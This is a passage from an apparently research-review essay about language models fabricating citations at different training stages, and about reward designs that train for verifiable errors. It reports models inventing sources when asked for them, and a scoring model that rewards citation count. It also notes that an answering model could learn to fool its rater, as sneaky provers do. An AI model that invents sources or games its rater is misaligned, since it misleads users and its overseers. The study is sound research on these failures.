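Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about American federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. He tested three families of open models at four stages each: as the base model, after training on example answers, after preference training, and as the final release. The models had to cite from memory. Each of the 12 models answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations,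 one said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. A program looked up the resulting 40,840 citations in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm.

The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
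|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The figure was about 45% when the further-trained models were asked for a longer answer, so length explains only part of the increase. When Naboulsi added three more models, the increase for further-trained models, now from 35.2% to 74.9%, hardly changed. The result for base models did change, because the one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also invented more citations when asked for them. The OLMo2 base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version, so the low figures for the original base models aren't evidence that they were careful.

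Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase fabrication most on obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest. This prediction failed, because fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% on those questions but about as steeply on well-known ones. Most of the increase had appeared by the first stage of further training, when a model imitates example answers and is not yet rewarded for pleasing raters, so it is hard to blame raters' preferences for most of the problem. Naboulsi answers his title question "possibly, but not proven", and he accepts that instruction-following alone could explain the results. If a model must supply two references, can't look anything up and doesn't remember any, it has to invent them or ignore the instruction.

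To test what a careless evaluator would reward, Naboulsi built a simple scoring model that used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and publications looked. It favored the final OLMo2 model's answers over the base model's 85.8% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure dropped to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The scoring model was therefore rewarding the number of citations rather than how convincing they looked. This shows how a bad reward could encourage fabrication, but not that developers used such a reward.

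The fabrication rates are uncertain. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, without seeing the program's results, and found that it had caught 78% of the fabrications and that 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The reviewing model also became more likely to flag citations as fabricated partway through the work. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others, so the comparisons between stages are more reliable than the percentages.

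### Real sources that don't support the claim

Developers can largely prevent invented sources by making the model quote from pages it has retrieved, as WebGPT and GopherCite did. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder for a rater to catch, because the link works and the page looks relevant. Naboulsi's study can't show how common such citations are, since the reviewing model put none in that category.

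Sim and colleagues' citation scores give some idea of how often small models cite sources badly. Before the special training, Qwen3 models answering without reasoning scored as low as 26.8 out of 100 on questions that ask for lists and 18.5 on ELI5. The scores combine precision and recall and also penalise redundant citations, so a score of 18.5 doesn't mean that only 18.5% of the statements had support. But they show that a model can be given the documents and still cite them badly, especially in long explanations.

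They provide little evidence about commercial products. Liu and colleagues' results for search engines date from early 2023 and are probably out of date. Citing a 2025 study, Naboulsi lists fabrication rates of 17–33% for commercial legal research tools. He finds these the most troubling of the published figures because the tools search a database of cases before answering, which is supposed to prevent fabrication.

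### Rewarding the rater's accuracy

None of these source-based methods trains directly for error verifiability. WebGPT and GopherCite reward approval, Chen and colleagues reward the absence of contradictions, and Sim and colleagues reward correct answers with supporting citations. Zhu and colleagues used balanced verifiability to evaluate answers, not to train models. LACIE comes closest, but it only changes how confident the model sounds and gives the listener no source.

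Giving a model a reward of 1 whenever the rater's verdict is right, and 0 otherwise, would encourage it to give obviously wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters accept 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785. A model that answered every question with obvious nonsense would get an average reward of 1, because raters would correctly reject every answer.

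A better rule would give 1 point for a correct answer that the rater accepts, −1 for a wrong answer that the rater accepts, and 0 for a rejected answer. The nonsense model would score 0, and the original model would score 0.665 − 0.18, or 0.485. If the original model's evidence improved until raters rejected all of its wrong answers, it would score 0.665. If it were instead right 80% of the time, and raters accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers as before, it would score 0.64. The model's score would therefore rise if it were right more often or if its mistakes were easier to see.

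Such a reward needs an answer key and a rater fast enough for training, which in practice means a model. The answering model could learn to fool that particular rater, as the sneaky provers do in prover-verifier games. The rater would also need to see the source, not just the passage the answering model quoted, to detect a quotation taken out of context.
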